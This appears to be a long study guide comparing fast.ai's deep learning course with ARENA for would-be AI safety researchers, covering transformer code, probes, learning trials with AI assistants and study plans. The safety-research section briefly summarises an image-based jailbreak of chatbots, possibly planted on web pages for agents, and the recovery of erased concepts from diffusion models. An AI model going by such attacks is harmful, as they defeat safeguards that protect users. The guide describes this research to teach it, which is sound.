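For simplicity, the three values here are the single numbers 6, 0 and 3. Without the mask, every token receives their average, 3. With it, the tokens receive 6, 3 and 3. If a word whose value is 9 replaces "dragged", the third word, all three results change to 5 without the mask, so the first two positions contain information about a later word. With the mask, only the last result changes to 5.

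That leak would ruin training on next-token prediction. The model makes a prediction at every position at once, and at "film" the correct answer is "dragged". Without the mask, it can learn to copy the token one place to the right. Given 128 tokens of input, it could copy 127 of the 128 answers, since only the last lies outside the input. Even if it guessed the last one at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, its average loss would be about 10.8/128, or 0.08, far lower than any language model achieves without seeing the answers. But given only "The film" to continue, it would have no third word to copy, and it would have learned no other way to predict one.

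In code, the change to lesson 24's attention takes three extra lines:

```
scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / d**0.5
n = scores.shape[-1]
future = torch.ones(n, n, device=scores.device).triu(1).bool()
scores = scores.masked_fill(future, float('-inf'))
weights = scores.softmax(dim=-1)
```

`triu(1)` keeps the ones above the diagonal, which are the pairs where the second token comes later.

Two plausible versions of this code are wrong. The first sets the later scores to 0, which doesn't remove them because e⁰ is 1. The second sets the later weights to 0 after the softmax, which leaks information more subtly. If all three scores are 0, the second row becomes (1/3, 1/3, 0). If the third token's score is ln 2 instead, the row becomes (1/4, 1/4, 0). The first two weights therefore depend on a token that should be hidden, and the model can learn to use this during training.

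Attention also needs information about the order of the tokens. Without a mask or any position information, it gives each word in "dog bites man" exactly the same result as in "man bites dog". LxMLS's *Transformers Day 4*, teaching material from the Lisbon Machine Learning School, describes three solutions. The original transformer adds sines and cosines of the position at different frequencies. With only four numbers per token, position 1 would get (0.84, 0.54, 0.01, 1.00) and position 2 would get (0.91, −0.42, 0.02, 1.00). GPT-2 learns a list of numbers for each position, as the image model in lesson 25 does. Llama and Mistral use **rotary embeddings**, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so position affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them.

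The other parts are mostly familiar from the course. The input is token embeddings instead of pixels. Each block normalises a copy of the residual stream, applies attention and adds the result back, then does the same with a small two-layer network. A final linear layer produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks and 768 activations per token. Its token embedding table holds about 39 million (50,257 × 768) of its 124 million parameters. The model uses the same table to produce the logits. Within each block, the small network has twice as many parameters as attention.

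A learner who has finished the foundation lessons of Part 2 could build all this in a few days. A good test of readiness for safety work is to load GPT-2's published parameters into the finished model and compare its outputs with those of the original.

### How the course compares with ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a programme in London that teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety. Its ninth round ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026 and included an optional first week on the fundamentals. The exercises are free online. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) counts five chapters: fundamentals (six sets of exercises), transformer interpretability (12 sets and some monthly problems), reinforcement learning (five sets), evaluations (five sets) and alignment science (five sets).

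In the table below, "taught" means learners work on the topic directly, and "touched" means it comes up briefly or in a different setting. The middle column includes the course book.

| Topic | fast.ai | ARENA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | taught | taught |
| Positional encoding | touched, for images | taught |
| Residual stream | touched, as residual connections | taught |
| Sampling text | touched, with a recurrent model | taught |
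| Pretraining a language model | touched, with a recurrent model | taught, on a small scale |
| Reinforcement learning | absent | taught |
| Training from human feedback | absent | taught |
| Evaluations of behaviour | absent | taught |
| Agents | absent | taught |
| Multi-GPU work | touched | not on the topic list |

The gaps in the first five rows are fairly easy to fill, because someone who can write the masked attention above already has most of the knowledge they need. The next four are much bigger, because they involve ways of training and testing that have no counterpart in the course.

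Every model that learners train at fast.ai has a target for each example, such as a breed, a rating or the noise in an image. Reinforcement learning replaces these targets with rewards for the answers that the model produces. GRPO, a method that ARENA covers, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model tries a sum four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, no reward is above the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

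Training from human feedback usually adds a second model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. The chatbot can then learn to give answers that the second model scores highly but people don't want. A learner who knows only supervised training won't have met this problem, which is central to safety research.

ARENA has also moved closer to current research. After its January and February 2026 round, it added the chapter on alignment science, with exercises on emergent misalignment, reasoning models and "investigator agents", which are models that test other models. Each of the chapter's five exercise sets should take a day or two.

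ARENA looks weaker on large-scale training. Its 2026 topic list doesn't mention using several GPUs, although its second round, in 2023, had a part called "training at scale". The course does slightly better because Lesson 20 uses Accelerate, a Hugging Face library that can spread training over several GPUs, though the lesson is mainly about speed. One GPU is usually enough for small models and methods like LoRA, so this gap needn't delay a first experiment.

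The best evidence on what people learn from ARENA is a survey of the 26 people who finished the round in May and June 2026. ARENA reports that their average confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and in implementing training from human feedback from 4.6 to 8.5. These are self-assessments from a strong group. ARENA received 571 applications, and 12 of the 26 held or were working on doctorates. They also had teaching assistants and studied full-time, yet some got through only about half of the interpretability exercises.

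Several participants found the exercises on evaluations less polished than the rest. Some wanted more guidance on what makes a good test, including baselines and statistical significance. Part 1 complements ARENA here because it is strong on baselines and choosing validation data, although it covers little about significance. On average, the participants thought they could have learned the evaluation material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. If they are right, a fast.ai learner who can get help with only one of the two should get it for reinforcement learning.

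### What carries over from images and tables

Kaieda's experience suggests that basic PyTorch skills make a big difference in ARENA. The first chapter on transformers uses einsum heavily, and Kaieda got stuck on it. Kaieda could read the mathematics but found it hard to picture how the dimensions moved around. Part 2's exercises on broadcasting and matrix multiplication train this skill, which also applies to language models even though the exercises use images of digits.

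Optimisation methods carry over to language models almost unchanged, including the training loop, AdamW, learning-rate schedules and gradient accumulation. Batch normalisation and convolutions are far less useful, and few of the tricks for altering training photos have an equivalent in text. For example, reversing a sentence as you would flip a photo gives nonsense.

**Embeddings** also carry over. In the film recommender, a film keeps the same list of numbers for every viewer. In a language model, the embedding for "bank" is only a starting point, and the activations in later layers differ between a sentence about money and one about a river. A researcher who wants to know how the model represents a word in a particular sentence has to look at these later activations.

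Part 2 of the course introduces **residual connections** in its image networks. A layer with a residual connection computes x + f(x) instead of f(x), so the gradient can flow straight back through the x term. If each of 50 layers passed back only 90 per cent of the gradient, about 0.5 per cent would reach the first layer, whereas the direct path through residual connections passes back all of it.

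Interpretability researchers also use this addition in a way the course doesn't cover. The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added, so a researcher can split a logit difference into contributions from each part. If the logit for "Rome" is 4 higher than the logit for "Paris", the embedding might account for 0.5 of that, one attention layer for 3 and everything else for the remaining 0.5. The parts add up only if the researcher holds the scale of the final normalisation fixed. The result shows only direct effects, so it misses any effect a layer has by changing what later layers do.

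**Overfitting** takes a different form at each stage of a language model's training. Developers often pretrain on so much text that the model sees most of it only once or a few times, which leaves less opportunity to memorise. Fine-tuning on a thousand conversations for several epochs brings back the overfitting described in Part 1. Test questions can also leak into the training data. A learner can't prevent this by splitting data carefully, since the developer may have trained the model on those questions years earlier. Writing new questions is often the only reliable solution.

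Probes overfit easily. The first Titanic model in lesson 5, with one coefficient per column and later a sigmoid, is in effect a linear probe, but it has 12 columns, while a probe on GPT-2 has 768. With 600 statements and 768 activations, a linear probe can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the statements to the groups at random, so perfect training accuracy is not useful evidence. Besides validating on new statements, the researcher can check the method by training a second probe on shuffled labels.

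An experiment in lesson 25 closely resembles probing. Howard took the encoder that compresses images for Stable Diffusion, ran ImageNet's photos through it and trained a classifier on the compressed versions alone. After 40 epochs, the classifier picked the correct category, out of 1,000, for 66 per cent of images. By Howard's account, a ResNet-34 trained for longer on ordinary photos scores 73 or 74 per cent. The compressed images must therefore keep much of the information about what a photo shows. But the classifier was a deep network that could do a lot of processing itself, so its score doesn't show that the encoder represents categories in a simple way. Interpretability researchers often prefer linear probes for this reason.

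Transfer learning spread from images to text partly through Howard's own work. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, described the method behind the 2019 course's film-review classifier, including lower learning rates for earlier layers and gradual unfreezing. With 100 labelled examples, their model matched one trained from scratch on 100 times as many. OpenAI's paper on the first GPT cites this work as one of the closest to its own. The main practical difference now is that most fine-tuned chat models keep their original output layer, because the task is still to predict tokens. There is no random head to train first, so there is little reason for fastai's frozen epoch.

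### Safety research that still uses images

A learner who enjoys the image lessons can keep working with images in safety research. The bird classifier's possible reliance on backgrounds, for example, is an established research problem. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photos of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land. In the training data, only 56 waterbirds appeared on land, against 1,057 on water. A normally trained ResNet-50 classified about 97 per cent of the test images correctly on average, but only 60 per cent in its worst group. The result is a simple example of a model learning something its developers didn't intend, and the dataset is small enough for a learner to repeat the experiment on one GPU.

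Images are also convenient for studying **adversarial examples**, inputs altered to fool a model. A researcher can limit the change in each pixel to, say, 8 out of 255 and then search for the most damaging change within that limit. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so an equally small change to a sentence is harder to define. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) raised the best accuracy under such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, to 74 per cent. Without an attack, accuracy on the same dataset is close to 100 per cent. The field had been working on the problem for about ten years by then, so a quick solution for chatbots seems unlikely.

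Chatbots that accept pictures also combine the two kinds of model. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimised a single image that made a chatbot comply with many harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The attack uses the gradient to change pixels, as Howard does with the digit in lesson 9. It is a growing concern for agents that work from screenshots, because an attacker could put such an image on a web page.

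Part 2's diffusion lessons are most useful for research on image generators. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to stop it from producing nudity or imitating particular artists. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* (Pham et al., 2023) then recovered supposedly erased concepts from several such models by learning a new embedding to use in the prompt, without changing the models' parameters. Researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from language models must likewise determine whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped responding to the usual words.

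Interpretability also has roots in image models. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) traced how an image network combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels into a detector for cars. Its idea of a circuit, a small group of connected parts that does a recognisable job, is now standard in work on language models. Image models are a good place to learn the idea because pictures make it easier to see what an activation responds to, but most new interpretability work is on language models.

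### fast.ai's other language material

fast.ai has published more on language outside the main course. The most substantial is *A Code-First Introduction to Natural Language Processing*, a free course by Thomas from 2019. It starts with older methods, such as counting words and finding topics in a collection of documents, and goes on to recurrent networks and translation. Near the end it introduces the transformer and uses one to translate questions from French into English.

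That model has an encoder, which processes the French question without a mask, and a decoder, which generates the English one with a causal mask while also using the encoder's output. Removing the encoder and the connection to it leaves a decoder-only transformer. These two lessons fill the most important gap in lesson 24. The notebooks use the old version of fastai, so it makes more sense to watch the explanation and rewrite the model in PyTorch than to spend a day trying to run the original code.

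Howard's *A Hackers' Guide to Language Models*, a 90-minute video from September 2023, is closer to what people do with language models now. He explains tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning, runs open-weight models on his own computer, and fine-tunes Llama 2 to write database queries. It's a good overview for someone coming straight from Part 1. Its models and prices are badly out of date, and Howard doesn't build a transformer or say much about testing one.

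fastai's documentation also has a tutorial that fine-tunes GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. It's short, and it is the easiest way for a fastai user to see next-token training in familiar code. For large models, Answer.AI released software in March 2024 that can fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters on two gaming graphics cards. That goes further into multi-GPU work than the course does, though it is a tool for people who already know how to fine-tune a model.

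Together these cover tokenisation, the causal mask, sampling and fine-tuning reasonably well, but not reinforcement learning, behavioural evaluations or interpretability. A learner also has to piece the material together from different years and library versions. ARENA's exercises on building a transformer from scratch are the better choice for most people because they cover most of the same topics in one place with current code. Anyone who wants a slower explanation first could spend an evening on Thomas's translation lessons.

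## Doing the exercises when an AI model can write the code

In 2026, AI models can complete every notebook in the course, so a learner can get working code without spending weeks on the exercises. Writing the code by hand is only worthwhile if it teaches something that reading the code doesn't. Several research groups have tested this in trials since the start of the year.

### Anthropic's trial

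The trial most like a fast.ai exercise is reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

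The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Anthropic, they averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for the people who coded by hand. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on debugging questions. The median programmer without AI hit three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people to debug, which is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

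They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
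| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 33 per cent, while the 12 in the bottom half averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers.

People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so copying out a fast.ai notebook line by line is probably a waste of time.

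### Other trials

The quiz in Anthropic's trial came straight after the task. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) also tested students two days later. Fifty-five computer science students worked on three small problems in C. Those with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the programs, and those with ordinary web search scored 69. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent and the web search group 53. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52. Neither group forgot much, so the gap must have opened while they were working. Some questions were about details of the programs, so the scores partly reflect memory of that code rather than general skill.

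Coding agents, which edit the user's files directly, leave even less for the learner to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), 54 students built a browser game with either an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users built better games in less time but understood their code much less. When everyone had to add features without the agent, the agent users did slightly better, but they did worse once the results were adjusted for the better code they started from.

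*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested whether novices could maintain a program after losing access to AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77 per cent failed. Another group had to explain each piece of AI-written code before the editor would accept it. This group's original programs were just as good, and only 39 per cent of its members failed the maintenance task. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes what seems to be the same experiment and reports that 31 per cent of the people who never had AI failed (8 of 26). With groups this small, 39 and 31 per cent are practically the same.

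Outside programming, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students learn. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the AI users had asked for explanations. The few who had AI do the writing for them no longer had an advantage after a week.

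This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the programming trials. AI users spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which helps if the test is about gene editing. But in a programming exercise, writing the code is much of what the learner is meant to practise.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants, and found no clear effect on exam scores (0.14 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). Students with AI did much better when they could also use it in the exam (0.76), but no better when they couldn't (−0.06).

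Restricting the AI may help, but the evidence is mixed. In a 54-person trial, *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports the largest gains for those whose assistant withheld complete solutions and gave them a place to run and debug code. *Knowledge Markers* cites another trial in which a tutor that gave only hints improved exercise scores but not learning. Another option is to teach people how to use AI. In a randomised trial in an introductory programming course, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning, though better prompts don't guarantee more learning.

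None of these trials followed people for long. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of using AI in place of practice tended to improve more slowly, except for competitors from elite contests. This is only a correlation, and people may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest.

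Most of the programming trials also used models that are out of date, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models are faster and make fewer mistakes, so the time savings are probably larger today. But learners who delegate also see fewer errors, so they get even less practice fixing them.

### How much to write by hand

fast.ai's answer is to write most of it, in very small pieces. Whitaker traces the Solveit method to the mathematician George Polya, whose 1945 book *How to Solve It* has four steps: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back. In Whitaker's example, the task is to extract and sort the first column of a list of number pairs. The programmer splits the text into lines and looks at the result, takes the first number from each line and looks again, then sorts the numbers. Only then do the pieces go into a function. The programmer can ask AI for help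 with any one step.

The Solveit platform is designed to make it awkward to delegate everything to the AI. The AI's code doesn't run until the user adds it to the notebook, and in learning mode suggestions appear only when the user presses a key.

*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) gives fast.ai's case against vibe coding, which means having AI produce large amounts of complex code, often with no intention of reading it. Thomas compares it to a slot machine that plays a victory tune when someone bets 20 cents and gets 15 back, because a stream of new code can feel like progress even when the program is unusable. Thomas also cites a trial by the research group METR in which developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

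That trial used tools from early 2025, and Balepur and colleagues note that METR has since acknowledged flaws in the design, including selection bias. The agent users in Balepur's study did recognise that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent. Thomas also lists failed predictions about AI, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 per cent of all code by late 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so that part of the essay is out of date. Answer.AI sells access to Solveit, which gives it a commercial interest in this argument.

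Some researchers who mentor newcomers in interpretability recommend using language models much more, to find and question papers, fill gaps in mathematics and write research code. For programming exercises, however, they want learners to use the model only as a tutor and not to paste its code. They also suggest summarising each new idea in your own words and asking a model to criticise the summary. Models tend to give flattering feedback, so it helps to tell the model that someone else wrote the summary.

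Al-Khalifa (2026) goes further in *From Code-Centric to Concept-Centric*, which describes a university course on language processing where students had AI write the code for seven labs, including one on fine-tuning transformers. Half the grade came from written answers about concepts and only a fifth from working code. The 19 students liked the course and said they had more attention left for the ideas. But there was no comparison group or independent test of what they had learned, and Al-Khalifa acknowledges that some may have used AI for the written answers too. Al-Khalifa also notes that students need some knowledge to check the AI's work, and that people have traditionally gained it by writing code.

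Learning syntax is a weak reason to write the code by hand, since a safety researcher gains very little from remembering the arguments to a plotting function. Learning to debug is a much better reason, because researchers who delegate the engineering spend more time judging experiments they didn't write. Writing a few training loops by hand takes little time and teaches them what can go wrong.

### Using AI during one lesson

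Take the Titanic network in lesson 5. After watching the video, the learner could work through it like this:

1. **Write the central parts unaided.** These are the validation split, the loss, the training loop and the accuracy calculation. Before running each piece, write down what it should print, such as the shape of a tensor or a rough value for the loss.
2. **Delegate the rest.** AI can download the data, draw the charts and supply forgotten syntax. When something breaks, spend 15 minutes on it before asking for help, and then ask what the error means instead of asking for corrected code.
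3. **Test explanations by running something.** Suppose the AI says that `model.eval()` stops PyTorch from tracking gradients. If so, a loss calculated after that line should have `loss.requires_grad` set to `False`. It prints `True`, because that is the job of `torch.no_grad()`.
4. **Explain AI-written code before using it.** Sankaranarayanan's scoring scheme works well here. Restating the code earns one point out of five, and a pass takes three, for explaining why it works. "This line resets the gradients" would fail. "PyTorch adds new gradients to the old ones, so without this line each step would repeat earlier ones" would pass. A second AI model can do the marking, with instructions to reply to a poor answer only with questions.
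5. **Take a closed-book test a day or two later.** With AI switched off and the notebook closed, write a training loop for a different table of data from an empty file. Looking up function names in the PyTorch documentation is fine.

It's worth closing the AI window during the first and last steps. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. In early pilots of Anthropic's trial, up to 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

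As another part of the test, the learner could ask an AI model to add to a working loop one mistake that causes no error message, and then try to find it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a similar exercise for programming students. About half of them found it easy to locate and fix the bugs, and one liked seeing bugs other than "the ones you are always making yourself".

### A training script with a hidden fault

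Suppose a researcher has a language model's activations for 900 true statements and 100 false ones, and asks an AI model to train a probe that detects the false ones. The AI notices that the classes are uneven and balances them:

```
def train_probe(acts, labels, epochs=200):   # label 1 = false statement
    true_idx = (labels == 0).nonzero().squeeze()
    false_idx = (labels == 1).nonzero().squeeze()
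    pick = torch.randint(len(false_idx), (len(true_idx),))
    idx = torch.cat([true_idx, false_idx[pick]])
    idx = idx[torch.randperm(len(idx))]
    n = len(idx) // 5
    valid, train = idx[:n], idx[n:]

    probe = nn.Linear(acts.shape[1], 1)
    opt = torch.optim.AdamW(probe.parameters(), lr=1e-3)
    for epoch in range(epochs):
        for b in train[torch.randperm(len(train))].split(64):
            logits = probe(acts[b]).squeeze(-1)
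            loss = F.binary_cross_entropy_with_logits(
                logits, labels[b].float())
            loss.backward()
            opt.step()
            opt.zero_grad()
        with torch.no_grad():
            guess = probe(acts[valid]).squeeze(-1) > 0
        right = guess == labels[valid].bool()
        print(epoch, right.float().mean().item())
```

The training loop is fine. It resets the gradients, shuffles the training data and never updates the probe on the batch called `valid`. The fault is that the script balances the classes before it splits the data. It draws 900 false statements at random from the 100 available, so each appears about nine times. After the split, nearly every false statement in the validation set is also in the training set, so the probe can classify it correctly by memorising it.

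A learner who has written a few splits by hand would probably get suspicious on counting the labels. The validation set has 360 examples, and about 180 of them are false statements. The whole dataset contains only 100. This line confirms the problem:

```
print(len(set(train.tolist()) & set(valid.tolist())))
```

It should print 0, but here it prints about 84.

The shuffled-label check for probes would also expose the fault. The learner shuffles the labels of the original 1,000 statements and runs the whole script again. A sound script should score about 50 per cent on balanced validation data. This one would score much higher, because the probe can still memorise the 100 statements labelled false, which appear again in the validation data.

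A current AI model would probably find the fault if asked to check for leakage, but the learner still has to think of asking. The one-line test is also better evidence for the answer than the model's confidence.

The solution is to split the original statements first and then balance only the training set. The validation set then has about 20 false statements. If the probe catches 16 of them, its detection rate is 80 per cent with a standard error of about nine points, so the researcher needs more false statements before drawing strong conclusions about the probe.

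## Deciding how much of the course to do

Spotting the fault in that script takes some practice at writing training code, but it doesn't require all 25 numbered lessons. Time spent on the course also leaves less time for experiments. Safety career guides used to recommend fast.ai to many beginners. Most newer guides recommend other material, and several warn against spending months on any courses.

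### What the career guides recommend

In about 2022, the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme gave its students a careers reading with a list of possible next steps. Under machine learning courses, the list gave Practical Deep Learning for Coders as the "default option". The reading also included advice to put learning first when in doubt.

In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) recommended fast.ai for practical experience, along with a more theoretical course taught by either Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun. People who already knew how deep learning works would probably do better with PyTorch's own tutorials.

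The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has changed which courses it emphasises. Its long career review, *AI safety technical research*, includes fast.ai among several introductory courses and describes it as "focused on practical applications". The review also advises readers to find out how much machine learning a role requires before spending hundreds of hours studying it. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours published *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources that its advisers often recommend. The list names five courses, including ARENA and Karpathy's Zero to Hero, but not fast.ai. It isn't presented as complete and it links to the older review, so the omission isn't a judgement against fast.ai. The most likely explanation is that better-targeted material now exists, such as ARENA, which was only getting started in 2022.

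*A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Nanda and Smith, calls fast.ai "a good intro, but a fair bit more effort than is necessary". It suggests watching a single video by Karpathy on how neural networks learn, then fitting a straight-line model on a GPU as a small exercise. After that, the learner fills in a notebook that builds GPT-2, without copying and pasting, and runs its tests.

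More recent advice for newcomers to interpretability is to spend at most one month on all the basics, including coding a transformer and learning the main techniques, such as probes and activation patching. Research projects start straight afterwards. This advice assumes readers already know Python and introductory machine learning.

A research lead at Timaeus, a small safety organisation, argues in *So you want to work on technical AI safety* that people generally overestimate how much they need to study. The post says that three to six months of nothing but study is usually inefficient, because people find out which skills a research project needs by starting it. It links to an in-depth guide, almost certainly fast.ai's course, that builds Stable Diffusion in its second part, and says the guide may be "overkill".

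BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, tells experienced software engineers that they don't need to spend hundreds of hours on machine learning. It says they can already help by making evaluations reliable or by getting an experiment that works on 1,000 examples to run on millions. For those who want to study more, it recommends ARENA. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* also recommends ARENA, along with PyTorch and Karpathy's video on reproducing GPT-2, and gives a total of about a year for learning and job hunting.

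The advice to study less is persuasive, but it comes from people who already know the basics and may have forgotten how long those took to learn. The research lead at Timaeus had a doctorate in combinatorics and had worked as a software engineer for a couple of years. A few tutorials may well be enough for someone with that background, but a web developer who hasn't used calculus since school will probably need more, and Part 1 is a good place to learn it.

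### How long the course takes

fast.ai gives no overall study time for the current Part 1. The estimates below assume ten hours of assignments for each of its eight numbered lessons, the figure Howard gave in 2019, when the lessons were a little longer.

In *Lesson 9*, the first lecture of Part 2, Howard expects about ten hours of work on each video. He doesn't say whether that includes watching it, so the estimate for the 17 lessons is a range.

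| | Video | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 13.5 hours | 80 hours | about 95 hours |
| Part 2 | just over 30 hours | 140 to 170 hours | 170 to 200 hours |
| Both | about 45 hours | 220 to 250 hours | 265 to 295 hours |

The time people set aside for the course varies a lot. In the forum thread *Time to set aside for assignments?*, a learner planning a study group assumed ten hours of assignments per lesson and estimated that four full days would cover only the first three or four lessons. Another learner thought the group could manage two lessons a day, which would finish Part 1 in four working days, because nobody has to master one lesson before starting the next. At the other extreme, Howard knows of people who have taken a year's sabbatical to study the course.

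Few people can study for 40 hours a week. One software engineer with a full-time study grant planned on 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20. At 20 hours a week, the whole course takes 13 to 15 weeks. A month at that rate is about 87 hours, which isn't enough to finish Part 1.

The one-month limit is a slightly unfair test of Part 1, because it assumes the learner has already had an introduction to machine learning, which is what Part 1 provides. The limit does count against Part 2, which would take eight and a half to ten weeks and still not have the learner build a language model.

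Howard said at the start of Part 2 that people can use these models without knowing the details, but that the details would be very helpful to anyone who wanted to become a researcher. The foundations are more helpful to a researcher than the image lessons. According to the course page for lesson 9, the material normally belongs in postgraduate programmes and takes "plenty of hours of study", so it makes sense to choose lessons carefully.

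A student giving advice in 2022 guessed that going from beginner to original safety experiments takes roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. The student had not yet reached the end of that path, but the guess gives some sense of scale. The two parts of fast.ai together would take between a fifth and two fifths of that time.

### What learners report

Accounts by people who went from fast.ai into safety research are hard to find. The clearest is the grant-funded engineer's *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, from late 2022. The engineer had three and a half years of professional experience and was halfway through fast.ai, with no other background in machine learning. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for several months of study. By the end, the engineer had reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, built a transformer from scratch and won a place in Berkeley with SERI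 MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers now called MATS.

In the post, the engineer credits tutors, early feedback on the study plan and a change of direction. The engineer originally planned to go deeper into reinforcement learning but switched to transformers after a couple of months, and thinks the switch was decisive for the application. The engineer also assumed at first that a full linear algebra course had to come before any PyTorch, which turned out to be "very far from true".

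The post doesn't say what fast.ai contributed. If "halfway" meant half of Part 1, that was perhaps 45 hours of work, compared with over 400 during the grant. The course may also have helped the engineer decide that machine learning was worth pursuing, but most of the preparation came later.

*Continuing Education* is by a programmer who took the 2020 edition out of an interest in AI safety, between a short Google course and LeCun's course at New York University. The main lesson they took from fast.ai was to compare a model with a good baseline, often a simple rule that captures part of the pattern rather than a trivial one. They also felt that fast.ai and Google helped learners a little too much. LeCun's assignments had so little to do with the lectures that students had to teach themselves much of the material, which was slow but may have made it stick better. The post doesn't mention a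 job in safety.

People who learned on images elsewhere report similar gaps. One graduate, who had worked mostly on image networks during their degree, discovered AI safety in mid-2025 while doing a master's thesis. Most of the basics carried over, but the graduate had neglected transformers and reinforcement learning. They had read about transformers before exams without quite understanding them, and only did so after building one from scratch. ARENA's reinforcement learning exercises were also confusing until the graduate rewrote the algorithm without the supplied skeleton code.

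An iOS developer who had worked on image classification for a year joined an intensive safety course in Oxford in 2025 and was often the weaker partner in pair programming. The developer struggled most with PyTorch, linear algebra and tensor operations, then worked slowly through ARENA's fundamentals, and realised while applying for a research programme that they preferred engineering to research.

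These accounts are poor evidence about what works. People who succeed are more likely to write about it, and the one clear success also had a grant, paid tutors and years of programming experience. Nobody knows how the engineer would have done without fast.ai. The accounts are more reliable about where people got stuck, because learners can observe that directly. Learners repeatedly report trouble with tensors and transformers, as Kaieda did in ARENA, so a learner with limited time should take the lessons on arrays from Part 2 and get to a language model early.

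### Three routes through the material

The routes below allow 12 hours for a full lesson, including the video, and two to six hours for a lesson where the learner needs only a particular topic. The other time estimates are rougher guesses.

| | Software engineer new to machine learning | Mathematician who codes little | Someone who already trains models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python practice | none | 50 h | none |
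| Part 1, full lessons | 1, 3, 5 (36 h) | 1, 5 (24 h) | none |
| Part 1, selected topics | 2, 4, 7 (10 h) | 3, 4 (6 h) | none |
| Pet classifier in PyTorch | 15 h | 20 h | none |
| Part 2, full lessons | 13 (12 h) | 11, 14 (24 h) | none |
| Part 2, selected topics | 11, 12, 14, 16, 17 (24 h) | 12, 13, 16, 17 (20 h) | 16, 17, 24 (8 h) |
| GPT-2 from scratch | 30 h | 40 h | 25 h |
| Steering exercise | 5 h | 8 h | 5 h |
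| Total | about 130 h | about 190 h | about 40 h |

**The software engineer** can already write and debug programs, but isn't used to programs that run without errors and give wrong answers. Lessons 1, 3 and 5 deal with this best, especially if the engineer does the pet-classifier rewrite straight after lesson 5. The engineer also needs data cleaning from lesson 2, the tokeniser and the Transformers library from lesson 4, and embeddings from lesson 7. Lesson 13 is worth doing in full because few engineers have worked out a gradient by hand. The useful topics in the other Part 2 lessons are broadcasting, einsum, modules, callbacks and hooks.

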